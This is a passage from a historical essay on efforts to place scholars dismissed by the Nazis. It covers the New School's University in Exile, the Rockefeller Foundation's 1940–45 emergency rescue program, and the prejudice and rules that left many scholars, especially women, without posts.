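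An entry gave a scholar's field, former post in Germany, and any new post abroad. A dean who needed a pathologist could see who was qualified, who was still looking, and who had only temporary work and might be willing to move. He still needed a colleague's opinion of the person's work. Becker et al. find that scholars whose former colleagues had already emigrated were more likely to emigrate themselves.

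The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1936* (1936) states that 835 of the 1,639 people on the list had found academic or scientific posts abroad, in 46 countries, and that 432 of these posts appeared to be permanent. That leaves 403 people in temporary posts and 804 with no academic post abroad, more than three years after the Civil Service Law. Some of the 804 were still in Germany. Others had emigrated and may have been earning a living outside research.

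Turkey's share varied by field. According to Physics Today, only six of the 129 physicists on the list went to Turkey, though this still made it their fourth most common destination.

### Alvin Johnson's University in Exile

Johnson directed the New School for Social Research, a college for adults in Manhattan that had no graduate school. He had also helped edit the *Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences*, which had many German contributors, so he already knew which German scholars' work he admired.

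In the spring of 1933 Johnson set out to raise $120,000 to pay 15 professors $4,000 a year for two years, about twice the Emergency Committee's usual grant per scholar. The businessman Hiram Halle pledged the whole amount, so Johnson did not have to persuade a department to take each scholar or find a second funder to match each grant. The two-year appointments were also long enough for non-quota visas.

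Emil Lederer, an economist who had just lost his chair in Berlin, helped Johnson choose the others and became the first dean. They wanted people who could teach together, mostly economists, sociologists and political scientists, though the psychologist Max Wertheimer also joined. The University in Exile, officially the Graduate Faculty of Political and Social Science, opened in October with 14 refugee scholars, according to the Botstiber Institute. In 1934 the group started a journal, *Social Research*, which gave its members somewhere to publish in English.

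American professors had little reason to object, because Johnson was creating new posts with outside money and there was no existing graduate faculty for the refugees to displace. But the plan could not help chemists or surgeons, and it helped only a few of the social scientists who needed work.

### What the two had in common

Both hosts became important destinations for dismissed Jewish academics. Becker and colleagues count 57 at Cambridge, 51 at Istanbul, 44 at Oxford, 31 at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, 29 at the New School, 23 at Columbia and 21 at Harvard. The figures include anyone affiliated with the university at any time between January 1934 and January 1945, however long they stayed. Someone who moved from Istanbul to the New School would appear in both totals. The New School's 29 also includes people who arrived during the war, when, as Time reported, Johnson was trying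 to get scholars out of France.

Both hosts could take many people at once because they were building new faculties. An established university might have had one vacancy in a field, and a department with its own preferences about whom to hire. Galip and Johnson each had to fill many posts within months and could make the decision almost alone. Schwartz's meeting produced 30 posts in a day, while the Academic Assistance Council paid direct grants to 49 people in its first year.

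Such hosts were rare, and a refugee organization could not create one. Iran was also founding a university in these years, and its diplomats in Europe supported German applicants, often citing Turkey as the model. But as Christl Catanzaro describes in Kubaseck and Seufert's volume, the government in Tehran could not agree on a policy for a long time, and only a few of the scholars reached Iran.

Placing scholars as a group also made them all depend on the same patron. Halle's pledge covered two years, after which Johnson had to find more money or let his faculty go. A professor who lost his job at the New School could look for another in the United States, because a non-quota visa admitted him as a permanent immigrant. A professor who lost his job in Istanbul could also lose his right to stay in the country.

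## The Rockefeller Foundation's wartime rescue program, 1940–1945

Since 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation had waited for universities to ask for particular scholars. In the summer of 1940 it began choosing scholars itself, and it sent most of them to Alvin Johnson's New School.

A few months before the rescue program began, the Rockefeller Foundation had seemed to be doing less for refugees. When the trustees closed the Deposed Scholars Fund in December 1939, they approved a wartime program for Europe that included some further rescue of scholars, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. But Raymond Fosdick, the president, wanted to keep the Foundation out of general relief. He had written that September that it could more usefully "keep burning the candle of the intellectual life" than try "to feed a Belgium or a Poland".

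Between April and June 1940, Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1940* (1940) explains that US Treasury rules then stopped American payments to the occupied countries. The Foundation could no longer pay for a scholar's research in Paris or Oslo, and could help him only if he left.

### The argument over who should choose

On 3 June 1940, as the evacuation from Dunkirk was ending, Joseph Willits, the Foundation's director for the social sciences, sent his fellow officers a memorandum titled *If Hitler Wins* (Willits, 1940). He predicted that millions of people would want or need to leave their countries and that the pressure on the Foundation to become a relief body would be "terrific". He suggested that the officers decide at once which small part of the task they could afford, and proposed moving the best scientists and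 scholars out of France, Britain and the conquered countries. Philanthropy Daily reports that he had in mind 100 people from Britain and 75 from France.

Willits wanted to "take the initiative and shop for the best" scholars. In a passage reproduced by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he proposed doing so "cold-bloodedly", on the assumption that first-class people would have poor prospects under Nazi rule. He thought this would make American universities more distinguished. He expected many campuses to have an "elbows out" attitude toward refugees but thought the Foundation could overcome it.

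Willits's proposal was close to a recruitment plan, since British professors still had their jobs in June 1940 and he was proposing to hire them away before the Germans could invade. Less than two weeks later, German troops entered Paris, and Willits repeated his appeal.

Thomas Appleget, a vice-president, disagreed. In a memorandum of 9 July he argued that the Foundation should not rescue scholars directly, because requests would overwhelm it and the Europeans it passed over would resent it. He also expected people to confuse "the hardboiled desire to save intellect" with "the humanitarian desire to save lives". He proposed giving $100,000 to Stephen Duggan's Institute of International Education, which had its own program for refugee scholars.

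Two days later, after talking to people inside and outside the Foundation, Appleget changed his mind. He wrote that the Foundation could not escape responsibility for deciding whom to help, because no other organization was as well equipped to select the scholars. Delegating the choice, he wrote, would be "simply a meaningless smoke screen".

Appleget had a good point, since the officers already knew many European academics through the Foundation's fellowships and research grants. If Duggan's institute had received the $100,000, it would probably have asked those same officers which scholars to fund. The rejected scholars could have guessed this, so delegating the selection would not have spared the Foundation much ill will.

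This settled who should choose, but the officers still had two reasons for choosing a scholar, personal danger and academic merit. A scholar could be in great danger without being one of the best in Europe.

### Five criteria

The Foundation set aside money for 100 scholars in what it called the Emergency Program for European Scholars. To qualify, a scholar had to:

- be outstanding in his field;
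- be in his productive years;
- have lost his position and be in some danger, for religious, racial or political reasons;
- seem likely to improve scholarship at American universities;
- have the promise of a teaching post for at least two years.

The third criterion was new because it required scholars to be in danger. It did not rank them by danger, so a scholar in a French internment camp did not automatically come ahead of one in a Lisbon hotel. The criterion also ruled out most of the people Willits had first wanted from Britain, as long as Britain was not invaded.

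"Productive years" could include a scholar's fifties. The Foundation tried to bring over the physiologist Otto Meyerhof, who was 56 in the summer of 1940, and the historian Marc Bloch, who was 54. The program also took some younger people. Philanthropy Daily names the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who was 31 that summer and not yet famous. It also lists the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the economist Ludwig von Mises, who in Vienna seven years earlier had shown Beveridge the list of dismissals.

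The last criterion came from the rules for non-quota visas. It also suited the Foundation financially, since a scholar without a longer-term post would soon need more money.

### Travel first, a permanent post later

Arranging a salary-sharing grant and getting a university's promise to keep the scholar could take months. Fosdick wrote in his review of 1940 that such long negotiations were "now out of the question" because many scholars were in extreme personal danger.

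The Foundation therefore reversed the order, paying first for the journey and two years' maintenance in the United States and leaving the search for a permanent job until after the scholar arrived. The New School supplied most of the temporary posts. By then it had about 50 displaced scholars on its faculty, up from 14 in 1933.

The Foundation took on a risk that universities had previously carried. If nobody wanted a scholar after two years, he would be unemployed in New York, where the Foundation had brought him. In 1940 the Foundation paid the Emergency Committee $10,000 for an assistant, office help and travel to look for permanent posts. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1941* (1941) records a second grant of the same size, and $2,500 for the New School to spend on research materials and scholars' travel, including trips to find work. The New School also received $35,000 to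 administer the program for two years from August 1940.

In the last months of 1940 the Foundation made 56 grants totaling $266,350, an average of $4,756 each. Spread over two years, the average grant came to less than $2,400 a year before deducting travel costs, compared with the $4,000 a year Johnson had paid his first refugee professors in 1933. Other funders, including the Carnegie Corporation, contributed to the program.

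Forty-five of the 56 grants went to the New School and 11 to other institutions. The scholars included biochemists, physiologists and mathematicians, whom a graduate school of social science would not normally have hired. Johnson's posts served mainly to get them into the country quickly. Scientists who needed a well-equipped laboratory had more reason to want one of the other 11 places.

The scholars' nationalities show how far the program had moved from Willits's first proposal:

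| Nationality | Scholars |
|---|---|
| German | 19 |
| French | 11 |
| Polish | 7 |
| Austrian | 5 |
| Russian | 5 |
| Norwegian | 3 |
| Spanish | 2 |
| Belgian, Czech, Italian, Swiss | 1 each |

None of the 56 was British. Germans and Austrians made up 43 percent, and many of them must already have been refugees when the war reached them. Willits had proposed bringing over the best people from newly conquered countries, but much of the program's early work was rescuing, for a second time, people who had lost their posts before the war.

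By the end of the year 19 of the 56 had arrived in the United States.

### Otto Meyerhof's route out of France

A refugee in France usually needed an American visa, a French exit permit, transit visas for Spain and Portugal, and a place on a ship from Lisbon. One visa or permit could expire while the refugee waited for another.

The Foundation closed its Paris office in June 1940 and opened a temporary one in Lisbon. Two of its officers, Daniel O'Brien and Alexander Makinsky, arranged visas and travel for the scholars.

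Meyerhof was among the first scholars the Foundation tried to help. He had won the Nobel Prize for Medicine for 1922 and worked at a Kaiser Wilhelm institute until 1938, when the Nazis forced him out because he was Jewish. He moved to Paris with his family. After the Germans took the city, he wrote to the Foundation, and by July 1940 he had a post at the University of Pennsylvania.

Late that month Makinsky thought he had found tickets for Meyerhof on a ship to the United States, but the reservations fell through for lack of money. On 31 July he wrote to Alan Gregg, the Foundation's director for the medical sciences, that 20,000 people in Lisbon were ready to leave for America and that practically all of them would pay much more than the official fare. Anyone who offered only the official fare was "already definitely handicapped". Makinsky was trying to make reservations without paying even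 that much in advance, so he had "naturally no chance at all".

The Foundation's income that year was $7.6 million, so it could easily have afforded a few inflated fares. But its representative in Lisbon apparently could not spend its money quickly or freely enough, so a refugee with cash could outbid him.

Meyerhof and his family had American visas but no permission to leave France. Under the armistice that France had signed with Germany in June, German citizens living in France as émigrés could not leave. Meyerhof was still a German citizen, although Germany had barred him from working. The Foundation, the University of Pennsylvania and the State Department all asked the French authorities for exit papers, but none succeeded.

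Meyerhof and his wife then left without papers. The Unitarian Service Committee, an American religious relief organization, helped smuggle them out, and they crossed the Pyrenees on foot. Spanish officials held them at the border and threatened to deport them until the American consulate helped get them released. They reached Lisbon and sailed in October. Just before the ship left, Meyerhof wrote to thank Makinsky for his "incessant help and interest". He took up his post in Philadelphia and died there in 1951.

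No single organization rescued Meyerhof. The job and the visa gave him somewhere to go, and few refugees had either. But he could not legally use them, so the Foundation needed help from people willing to break French law.

### American visas become harder to get

Meyerhof had his visa early. While the Foundation's officers were debating their program in the summer of 1940, the State Department was making visas harder to get. The speed of the German victories had convinced many Americans that spies and saboteurs had prepared the way, and officials feared that Germany would plant agents among the refugees. In late June the department told consuls to withhold a visa if they had any doubt about an applicant.

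Breckinridge Long, who soon became the senior official responsible for visas, wanted to go further. In an internal memorandum that month, he explained that consuls could reduce immigration without a change in the law by asking for more evidence and using administrative devices to "postpone and postpone and postpone" the granting of visas.

A professor applying for a non-quota visa did not have to join the waiting list, but he still had to satisfy the consul. From the summer of 1940, an advisory committee set up by President Roosevelt could also recommend some well-known refugees in danger for emergency visitor visas, which did not require a teaching post. Long's department soon resisted many of its recommendations.

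The rules became stricter again in June 1941. Consuls now had to refuse most applicants who had close relatives in German-controlled territory, on the theory that Germany could threaten the relatives to force the immigrant to spy. This rule was especially hard on families who had planned to travel in stages. From July, officials in Washington also reviewed applications that consuls had previously decided themselves, which added weeks or months.

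In July 1941, as the American consulates in occupied territory were closing, the Foundation closed its Lisbon office and no longer had any representatives on the European continent. It lost the people who knew which ships had places and which officials might sign a form, just as such ships and officials had become harder to find.

### Marc Bloch's family

Marc Bloch was one of the world's leading economic historians and a founder of the Annales school, which studied whole societies and economies instead of mainly kings and battles. When the war began, he left his chair at the Sorbonne to serve as a captain in the French army, though he was 53. After France's defeat, he looked for refuge in the United States, partly because of his Jewish origins.

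Earl Hamilton, an economic historian at Duke University, wrote to Willits on Bloch's behalf on 13 October 1940. Hamilton said that Bloch would raise the level of his subject in America, which was one of the program's criteria. He added that Bloch was probably in a precarious position and that helping him would be "an act of charity and brotherly love". Appleget had worried about people mixing scholarly and charitable motives, but it was natural for someone trying to save a colleague to appeal to both.

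The Foundation accepted Bloch that month. He did not hear until April 1941 that American visas were ready for himself, his wife and four of their six children. He was told to expect visas for the two eldest in June. The law may have caused the delay, since a professor's non-quota visa did not cover children aged 18 or over.

Makinsky began looking for places on a ship for the first six. Bloch replied that he and his wife could not leave without the other two. Makinsky was "completely out of sympathy" with this decision. He wrote on 28 April that Bloch would never get eight places on the same boat unless he waited until late autumn.

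Makinsky, in Lisbon, had seen how hard it was to get even two people onto a ship, and to him it seemed sensible to take any places available. But Bloch would have had to leave two of his children in a defeated country with no assurance that they could follow.

Then the French government barred men between 18 and 40 from leaving, including Bloch's eldest sons. On 31 July 1941 Bloch wrote to Johnson at the New School that he and his wife still felt unable to go without them. He added that nobody could foresee whether the restriction would last or what would happen to people under "the so-called racial laws".

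Bloch stayed in France and joined the Resistance in 1942. The Gestapo captured him in 1944 and shot him that June.

He had met the Foundation's criteria and had a post and a visa, and an office in Lisbon was trying to find him a ship. But the program was designed for individual scholars and the dependents whom immigration law allowed them to bring, and it had no good way to help a man with grown children.

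### The Emergency Rescue Committee in Marseille

The Emergency Rescue Committee worked very differently. A group of private citizens founded it in New York in June 1940, and that August it sent the journalist Varian Fry to Marseille with $3,000 and a list of about 200 artists, writers and political refugees. He expected to stay a few weeks but stayed for 13 months.

Fry's committee chose the first names in New York, but refugees soon lined up to see him, and he and his staff interviewed them and decided on the spot whom else to help. They paid small allowances to refugees waiting for papers. Fry used legal routes when he could. Otherwise he bought forged documents, changed money on the black market and sent people over the Pyrenees with guides. The armistice obliged France to hand over any German the German government named, so some of his clients could not safely wait for a permit.

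French police expelled Fry in September 1941, after the Vichy government and American diplomats had lost patience with him. Historians usually credit his office with helping about 2,000 people escape, among them the painter Marc Chagall and the political theorist Hannah Arendt. This figure includes family members and people who also had help from others, so it isn't directly comparable with the Foundation's count of scholars.

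Fry could move faster than the Foundation because he was in France, accepted legal risks and did not need to find each person a teaching job. But his clients often reached New York with no work and little money. The Foundation gave scholars who reached America two years to establish themselves. Meyerhof had both a salaried post waiting in America and smugglers to help him leave France.

### Willits ends the program

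In the spring of 1942 the officers began to discuss winding the program down. On 11 May Willits wrote to a colleague, Roger Evans, that the Foundation had never intended it as relief, though relief had "undoubtedly" been a factor in particular cases. The longer the program continued, he wrote, the more it tended "to take on the character of a relief program". He recommended closing it as quickly as the original objective and the Foundation's goodwill allowed.

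The Foundation also had practical reasons to stop. In October 1941 Germany had forbidden Jews to leave, in December the United States had entered the war, and the Foundation no longer had an office in Lisbon. The New School's administrative grant was due to end in July 1942, and the first scholars' two years of support would soon run out.

Willits could have argued on those grounds, but he argued instead from the program's purpose. If the aim was to bring the best available scholars to American universities, his position was consistent. Most of the outstanding scholars who could get out had already done so, and further grants would increasingly go to people whose strongest claim was the danger they were in.

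That danger was also the best argument for continuing. The Archive Center notes that the officers found the strict criteria harder to follow once they realized that those who could not leave might not survive. Mass deportations of Jews from France began that summer. But by then the Foundation probably couldn't have rescued many more scholars from occupied Europe, whatever it had decided in May. It could have helped more easily in 1940, when Makinsky was losing reservations for lack of cash.

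The Foundation's other aid to displaced scholars continued on a small scale until 1945.

### Who the 303 scholars were

The Foundation chose 89 scholars for the emergency program, 56 in 1940 and 33 later. Fifty-two, or 58 percent, came to America and took up teaching posts. Six accepted and spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe. The Foundation canceled the remaining 31 grants because the scholars could not leave or declined the offer. The Archive Center's count of 52 is more convincing than Philanthropy Daily's count of 49 scholars saved, because the Center accounts for all 89.

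"Declined" and "could not leave" are hard to separate, and Bloch could fit either description. In April 1941 he was free to refuse, in the sense that he had a visa and Makinsky was looking for a ship. By July he could have gone only by leaving his sons in a country that would not let them follow.

Together, the emergency program's 89 scholars and the Deposed Scholars Fund's 199 fall 15 short of the total of 303 for all the Foundation's refugee programs:

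| Group | Scholars |
|---|---|
| Deposed Scholars Fund, to the end of 1939 | 199 |
| Probably helped outside the emergency program after 1939 | 15 |
| Emergency program: reached America | 52 |
| Emergency program: spent travel money but did not get out | 6 |
| Emergency program: grant canceled | 31 |
| Total | 303 |

The 15 is a minimum if some people appear in both programs. For example, if five of the 89 had also been among the earlier 199, and the Foundation counted each person once, it would have needed to help 20 new people elsewhere to reach 303.

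The earlier effort had moved fewer scholars into new positions by the end of the 1930s than the 214 reported in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Saving European Intellectuals*.

The total of 303 includes the 31 people whose grants the Foundation canceled and the six who spent some of the money but remained in Europe. Without those 37, the total is 266. The Archive Center accurately describes all 303 as having been "awarded aid", but not all of them were rescued.

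### Was the program too small and too elitist?

The charges that the Foundation's refugee programs were too limited and too elitist are more serious for the war years, when lives were at stake. For both periods, the Archive Center answers that immigration quotas kept the numbers down and that the Foundation did not do large-scale relief.

Immigration quotas are a weak defense here too, because the program relied on non-quota visas. The Foundation could more fairly point to suspicious consuls, French exit rules and the shortage of ships. The results partly support this. The Foundation had money for 100 scholars, chose 89 and got 52 to America, so choosing more scholars would not have increased arrivals proportionately.

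The Foundation fixed the number of grants at 100 before it knew how many scholars could get out, and it was not short of funds. At the average grant for 1940, 100 grants would have cost about $476,000. That April, the trustees had taken $1.15 million from capital for a giant cyclotron, a machine for physics research, at the University of California. They could have funded more scholars in the summer and autumn of 1940, when escape was still relatively easy, and given agents in Lisbon more money. Fosdick himself called efforts of this kind "hopelessly inadequate", though he thought them worth making.

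The disagreement about elitism is mainly about values. The Foundation openly sought outstanding people and had few places to offer. Its officers selected for scholarly merit because they knew far more about scholarship than about who was most likely to be arrested. But in 1940 they were applying that standard to people who might die if refused. Under the earlier Deposed Scholars Fund, a scholar who did not qualify had usually lost the chance of a salary. Now a merely competent scholar who had taken refuge in France needed a way out as urgently as Meyerhof did, and the Foundation had no program for such refugees.

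## The scholars who were refused or never got out

Far more scholars asked the rescue organizations for help than received a grant. Some of those who received no grant still found work, but many stayed in Europe. Becker and colleagues found that the Nazis murdered, directly or indirectly, 6 percent of the Jewish academics dismissed in Germany.

A search for a post abroad could fail in four ways:

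- The scholar was ineligible from the start, for example because he had never held a teaching post.
- A university or committee thought the scholar was not distinguished enough.
- The scholar met the rules, and sometimes even had money, but no institution would act as host.
- A host made an offer, but the scholar could not get a visa, an exit permit or a passage.

Many people faced more than one of these problems, and one often led to another. For instance, a woman whom a university had kept in a junior post later looked less distinguished than a man of the same age.

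### What American universities wanted

Laurel Leff's *Well Worth Saving* (2019) is about the people American universities turned away. She follows eight scholars, none of them famous, who were still in Europe at the end of the 1930s. She found the title phrase in recommendation letters and case files, according to The Nation's *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*.

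Leff's main conclusion is that the universities' choices were not meritocratic. In *Laurel Leff's "Well Worth Saving"*, a short article about her book, Leff (2020) writes that the scholars who got jobs tended to be "world class and well connected" and to work in fields that American universities needed. They could not be too old or too young, too far to the right or left, or, above all, "too Jewish". It helped to have money, but not to be a woman.

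A great reputation could outweigh other objections, an advantage that less eminent scholars lacked. In November 1938 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, wrote on behalf of Bruno Rossi, a physicist whom the University of Padua had dismissed because he was Jewish. Compton conceded that bringing in more Jews could "promote serious antagonisms", but he called Rossi perhaps the world's leading investigator of cosmic rays and said that wasting his abilities would be a "world tragedy", according to Literary Hub.

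Becker and colleagues found support for this part of Leff's argument. They measured reputation by counting a scholar's entries in reference works published before 1933. Scholars in the top tenth of their subject were 11.5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939 than those in the bottom half, after allowing for age, rank and other differences. The number of papers a scholar had recently published made no clear difference.

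Knowing colleagues who had already emigrated also helped scholars leave. For every ten former colleagues who had left Germany by 1935, a scholar's chance of having emigrated by 1939 rose by about 5 percentage points. The mathematician Richard Courant, who left Göttingen in 1933, got a younger colleague, Fritz John, a temporary place at Cambridge. He then helped John get a permanent post at the University of Kentucky and later brought him to New York University.

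Leff has plenty of evidence of antisemitism at U.S. universities. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was willing to consider elite scholars but wrote that a "deluge of medium and good men of the Jewish race" in scientific posts would do a lot of harm. Roth (2020) reports in *As scholars tried to flee the Nazis, U.S. universities closed their doors* that Conant took some comfort in Yale having the same attitude. Leff told Inside Higher Ed that Hamilton College would consider only "Aryans" and that Dartmouth would consider a professor who was not "too Jewish".

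A college could make that distinction because the Nazis had dismissed many Christians with a Jewish parent or grandparent. In 1940 Dartmouth's president asked the Rockefeller Foundation for an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish", which, according to The Nation, ruled out Marc Bloch. Referees learned to write for such readers. In his Jewish Chronicle review of Leff's book, Colin Shindler quotes a description of one kind of acceptable candidate: "not at all of the disagreeable type". Some scholars offered to be baptized. Even the New School took care not to seem too Jewish, according to Bessner's *Rather More than One-Third Had No Jewish Blood* (2012).

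Universities wanted neither communists nor fascists, and Shindler writes that the Rockefeller Foundation tended to reject Jews with communist sympathies. Leff says American officials assumed that German professors in general were socialists or communists who would indoctrinate American students. In 1933 George Messersmith, the consul in Berlin, described German professors as "a very different type of man" from American professors.

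Age could rule out even a well-known scholar with loyal colleagues. Alfred Philippson, a geographer from Bonn, was 77 when American geographers raised enough money to move him and his family to Switzerland and support them there, but the Swiss finance ministry would not let the geographers deposit it in a Swiss bank. The Nazis sent the family to the Theresienstadt ghetto near Prague, where Philippson survived three years of imprisonment.

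Private money could make a candidate more attractive. The physicist Arthur von Hippel, who had left Istanbul in 1934, joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after a businessman offered to pay $1,500 of his $3,000 salary. The founder of an instrument company gave $2,400 for Arthur Korn's first year at the Stevens Institute of Technology. Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, quietly offered $600 a year to any American institution that would hire the astronomer Erwin Finlay Freundlich, who had fled from Prague in 1939. Freundlich went to St Andrews in Scotland instead.

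### Could the universities have hired more?

Professors received 944 non-quota visas between 1933 and 1941, only about 105 a year, not counting those for their wives and children. Leff thinks thousands more professors could have come, because the law set no limit on these visas.

The universities were only partly responsible for the low number. A professor needed a consul's approval as well as a job offer, and Leff puts much of the blame on the State Department. Officials required two years of continuous teaching and restricted which institutions' teachers could count as professors, excluding those at Berlin's Jewish seminary. They were strict with other immigrants too. Leff estimates that the United States admitted 200,000 refugees from Nazi Europe between 1933 and 1945, when the quotas would have allowed about 550,000.

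The count of 944 visas also leaves out professors who came on ordinary quota visas, which a professor with a sponsor could get in years when the German quota had places.

Reviewers mostly accepted Leff's argument, but some sympathized with the universities. Epstein writes in *Book Review* that more than 2,000 American professors, almost 10 percent of the total, lost their jobs between 1930 and 1933. Given these losses, the prejudices and the usual academic rivalries, she finds it "a wonder they hired as many refugees as they did".

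The Depression is a good explanation for why a college that was dismissing its own staff in 1933 refused a refugee. It is a weaker explanation for refusals later in the decade, or for those where an outside donor was willing to pay. It doesn't explain Conant's letter, because he objected to the number of Jews, not the cost.

Even institutions that wanted to help were short of money. According to Bessner, the New School's graduate faculty received more than 5,000 requests for positions a year from 1935. Epstein puts the number of European scholars it eventually hired at 180. Some people probably made more than one request, but the New School clearly had to refuse nearly everyone.

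Phoebus Levene, a biochemist at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York, received requests for help from about 40 scholars, many of them strangers, and thought he had been lucky to place about five. One of the strangers was Victor Egon Fleischmann, a 51-year-old Viennese with degrees in medicine, law and history, who wrote that he had "neither friends nor relatives in USA". Levene apparently did not help him. The Nazis sent Fleischmann to Dachau in August 1940, and he died there four months later.

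Leff told Inside Higher Ed that American academics were "very aware" of the persecution from letters, newspapers and professional newsletters. She accepts that not every professor who voted against an appointment knew their vote could lead to the scholar's death, but says that those who regularly tried to place refugees could have known.

What people could foresee when they refused a scholar depended partly on the date. A dean who turned down a chemist in 1934 could know that the man had lost his career, but no one could foresee that Germany would begin systematic mass murder seven years later. But by May 1940, the Princeton physicist Rudolf Ladenburg was writing that deportation to Poland meant "practically death" for a former student.

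Leff's eight scholars were all still in Europe at the end of the 1930s. Because this group excludes everyone who had found a post overseas by then, their fates don't show what happened to a typical applicant. The letters she found prove that prejudice affected hiring, but not how many more refugees the same universities would have hired without it on the same budgets.

Shindler reports Leff's view that British scholars showed "a much greater commitment and solidarity" than Americans. Becker and colleagues count 246 of the dismissed Jewish academics in Britain in January 1945 and 473 in the United States, which had far more universities. These numbers are consistent with Leff's view, though the comparison is rough and not all of the 246 had academic posts.

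### People the rules left out

The main rescue organizations looked for people who already had academic careers. Students whom the Nazis had kept from starting one could not show a dismissal, a list of publications or two years of teaching.

Hedwig Klein, born in 1911, studied Arabic at Hamburg. She completed a thesis in 1937 and passed her oral examination in 1938, but the authorities denied her the doctorate because she was Jewish. She did not qualify for a non-quota professor visa because she had never taught, and the Emergency Committee gave no grants to anyone under 30.

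Her best chance came through Carl Rathjens, a geographer who knew her from the university. He wrote to colleagues in the United States and India, and one in Bombay offered to help. According to Kotowski's *Scientific Networks*, Klein got a visa for India and sailed from Hamburg on 19 August 1939. Soon after the ship left Antwerp, its next port, German ships received orders to return home because the invasion of Poland was near. Within weeks India, as part of the British Empire, was at war with Germany.

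Back in Hamburg, Klein worked on an Arabic–German dictionary for the linguist Hans Wehr, for 10 pfennigs a word. The government wanted the dictionary to help translate Hitler's *Mein Kampf* into Arabic. On 2 November 1941, ten days after Germany banned Jewish emigration, she wrote to a banker with contacts in Turkey about the work she could do there as an orientalist, without mentioning the danger she was in. No reply is known. In July 1942 the Nazis deported her to Auschwitz, where they presumably murdered her soon after she arrived. The dictionary became a standard work, but its preface did not mention her persecution and murder until the 2020 edition.

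A few people tried to help those without academic careers. Carl Friedrich of Harvard and David Riesman of Buffalo asked American law and journalism schools to take refugee lawyers and journalists as students to retrain them. About 30 law schools agreed, according to *Ordinary Courage*, an interview with Leff (Horowitz, 2020). The journalism schools refused. Members of the New School's graduate faculty gave 3 percent of their salaries to help other exiles, particularly young scholars.

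### Women and interrupted careers

The few women who taught at German universities usually had junior posts. The main obstacle was the *Habilitation*. Without it a woman could work for years as an assistant and publish good research but could not become a professor.

Leff's eight scholars include the zoologist Leonore Brecher and the physicist Marie Anna Schirmann. The Nation writes that universities denied them the qualification because they were women, and that their junior posts counted against them when they tried to emigrate.

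Antisemitism is another explanation for Brecher's case. She worked at the Institute for Experimental Biology in Vienna. In *Destroyed research in Nazi Vienna*, a history of the institute, Taschwer (2020) writes that a secret group of antisemitic professors blocked her *Habilitation* in 1926. They also blocked that of Paul Weiss, a male colleague, which suggests that antisemitism was the main reason, though being a woman can't have helped Brecher. Weiss emigrated to the United States and became a famous biologist.

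Leff told Horowitz that some women lacked the qualification because Nazis ran their universities. Vienna rejected Brecher 12 years before the Nazis took over Austria, but Leff's broader point still applies to her. A committee that treated academic rank as a neutral measure of merit was partly relying on the judgment of people who had excluded Jews and women.

The historian Hedwig Hintze did get the qualification, but late. Born in 1884, she became the first woman to teach modern history as an adjunct professor at the University of Berlin in 1928, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Otto Hintze*. She taught there for five years. After 1933 she worked abroad, mainly in France, and late in 1938 she moved to the Netherlands.

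Hedwig Hintze had taught for less time than a man her age, who might have had 20 years' experience, and by 1935 she no longer met the American consuls' two-year teaching rule. She was also a left-wing liberal in a field whose American members did little for refugees. The Emergency Committee's records mention her, according to the archival index SNAC's entry *Hintze, Hedwig, 1884-1942*, but she never reached the United States. She killed herself in the Netherlands on 19 July 1942, days after the Nazis began deporting Jews from there to Auschwitz.

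Women also had fewer places to apply. Princeton, for example, appointed only men to its faculty. The non-quota visa did not cover husbands, so a married woman with an American offer might have to leave her husband behind or wait for him to get a quota visa.

In Becker and colleagues' data, women were 10 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1945 than men similar in rank, age, subject and other respects. For emigration by 1939, the difference was about half as large and could have been due to chance. These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence above. Comparing women with men of similar rank removes the disadvantage of having been kept in a low rank. The comparison also covers only about 50 women and counts emigration of any kind, so a woman who gave up physics to clean houses in London counts the same as one who became a professor.

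About 20,000 Jewish women came to Britain on domestic servant visas, according to Craig-Norton's *The untold stories of the Jewish women who became domestic servants* (2019). The visa required them to live and work in private homes, and few were prepared for such hard work.

### The federations of university women

Many academic women turned to women's organizations. The International Federation of University Women, founded in London in 1919, had 24,000 members in 30 countries by 1930, according to Oertzen (2012). Since the early 1920s it had offered women-only fellowships for a year's research abroad. After 1933 so many dismissed German scholars applied that the federation set up special programs, according to a research summary from the Fondation pour la Mémoire de la Shoah.

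Until the war, most of the federation's relief work began in Britain. The British Federation of University Women began helping colleagues from Germany early in 1933, according to Cohen's *The British Federation of University Women* (2010). At first it supported only scholars. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the British federation set up a refugee committee and put Erna Hollitscher, a graduate of the University of Vienna, in charge. That summer it extended its help to academic women in every profession, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Aid to Refugees*.

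The British federation thus dropped one of the rules that excluded people like Klein, just as demand was rising. About 400 academic women sought to enter Britain, according to Cohen (2010) in *Crossing borders*. Hollitscher also worked with Esther Simpson of the SPSL. *In Defence of Academic Women Refugees* (2011), a chapter on their relationship, notes that women are almost completely missing from histories of the rescue, which may be why the women's federations are so little known.

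Women's colleges could offer a place to work, which the federations could not. Helen Darbishire, the principal of Somerville College, Oxford, started a fund for dismissed German women scholars. Lotte Labowsky, who came to Somerville as a refugee in the 1930s, later became a fellow there.

The physicist Hedwig Kohn was another of Leff's eight. She had taught at Breslau and was still there in May 1940, aged 52 and without income. Her former teacher Ladenburg had spent six years looking for posts for her and other physicists. On 7 May he received a telegram warning that the Germans would deport her to Poland within weeks. Sweden would let her in only temporarily and wanted proof that she had a job waiting in the United States. *Laurel Leff '78 Remembers the Scholars Blocked from Escaping Nazism* (Hunt, 2019) reproduces Leff's account.

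Because Princeton would not hire a woman, Ladenburg turned to the American Association of University Women. On 25 May one of its staff, Esther Caukin Brunauer, wrote to the presidents of seven colleges, asking each for a letter of invitation for the following June. Meta Glass of Sweet Briar College in Virginia agreed the day after she got the letter. Mildred McAfee of Wellesley College also agreed, after a lot of prodding.

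The invitations were for the academic year 1941–42. The colleges did not have to fund a salary at once, but their promises helped Kohn get into Sweden before the Germans could deport her. From there, according to Shindler, she took the Trans-Siberian railway across the Soviet Union, then travelled through Japan to the United States.

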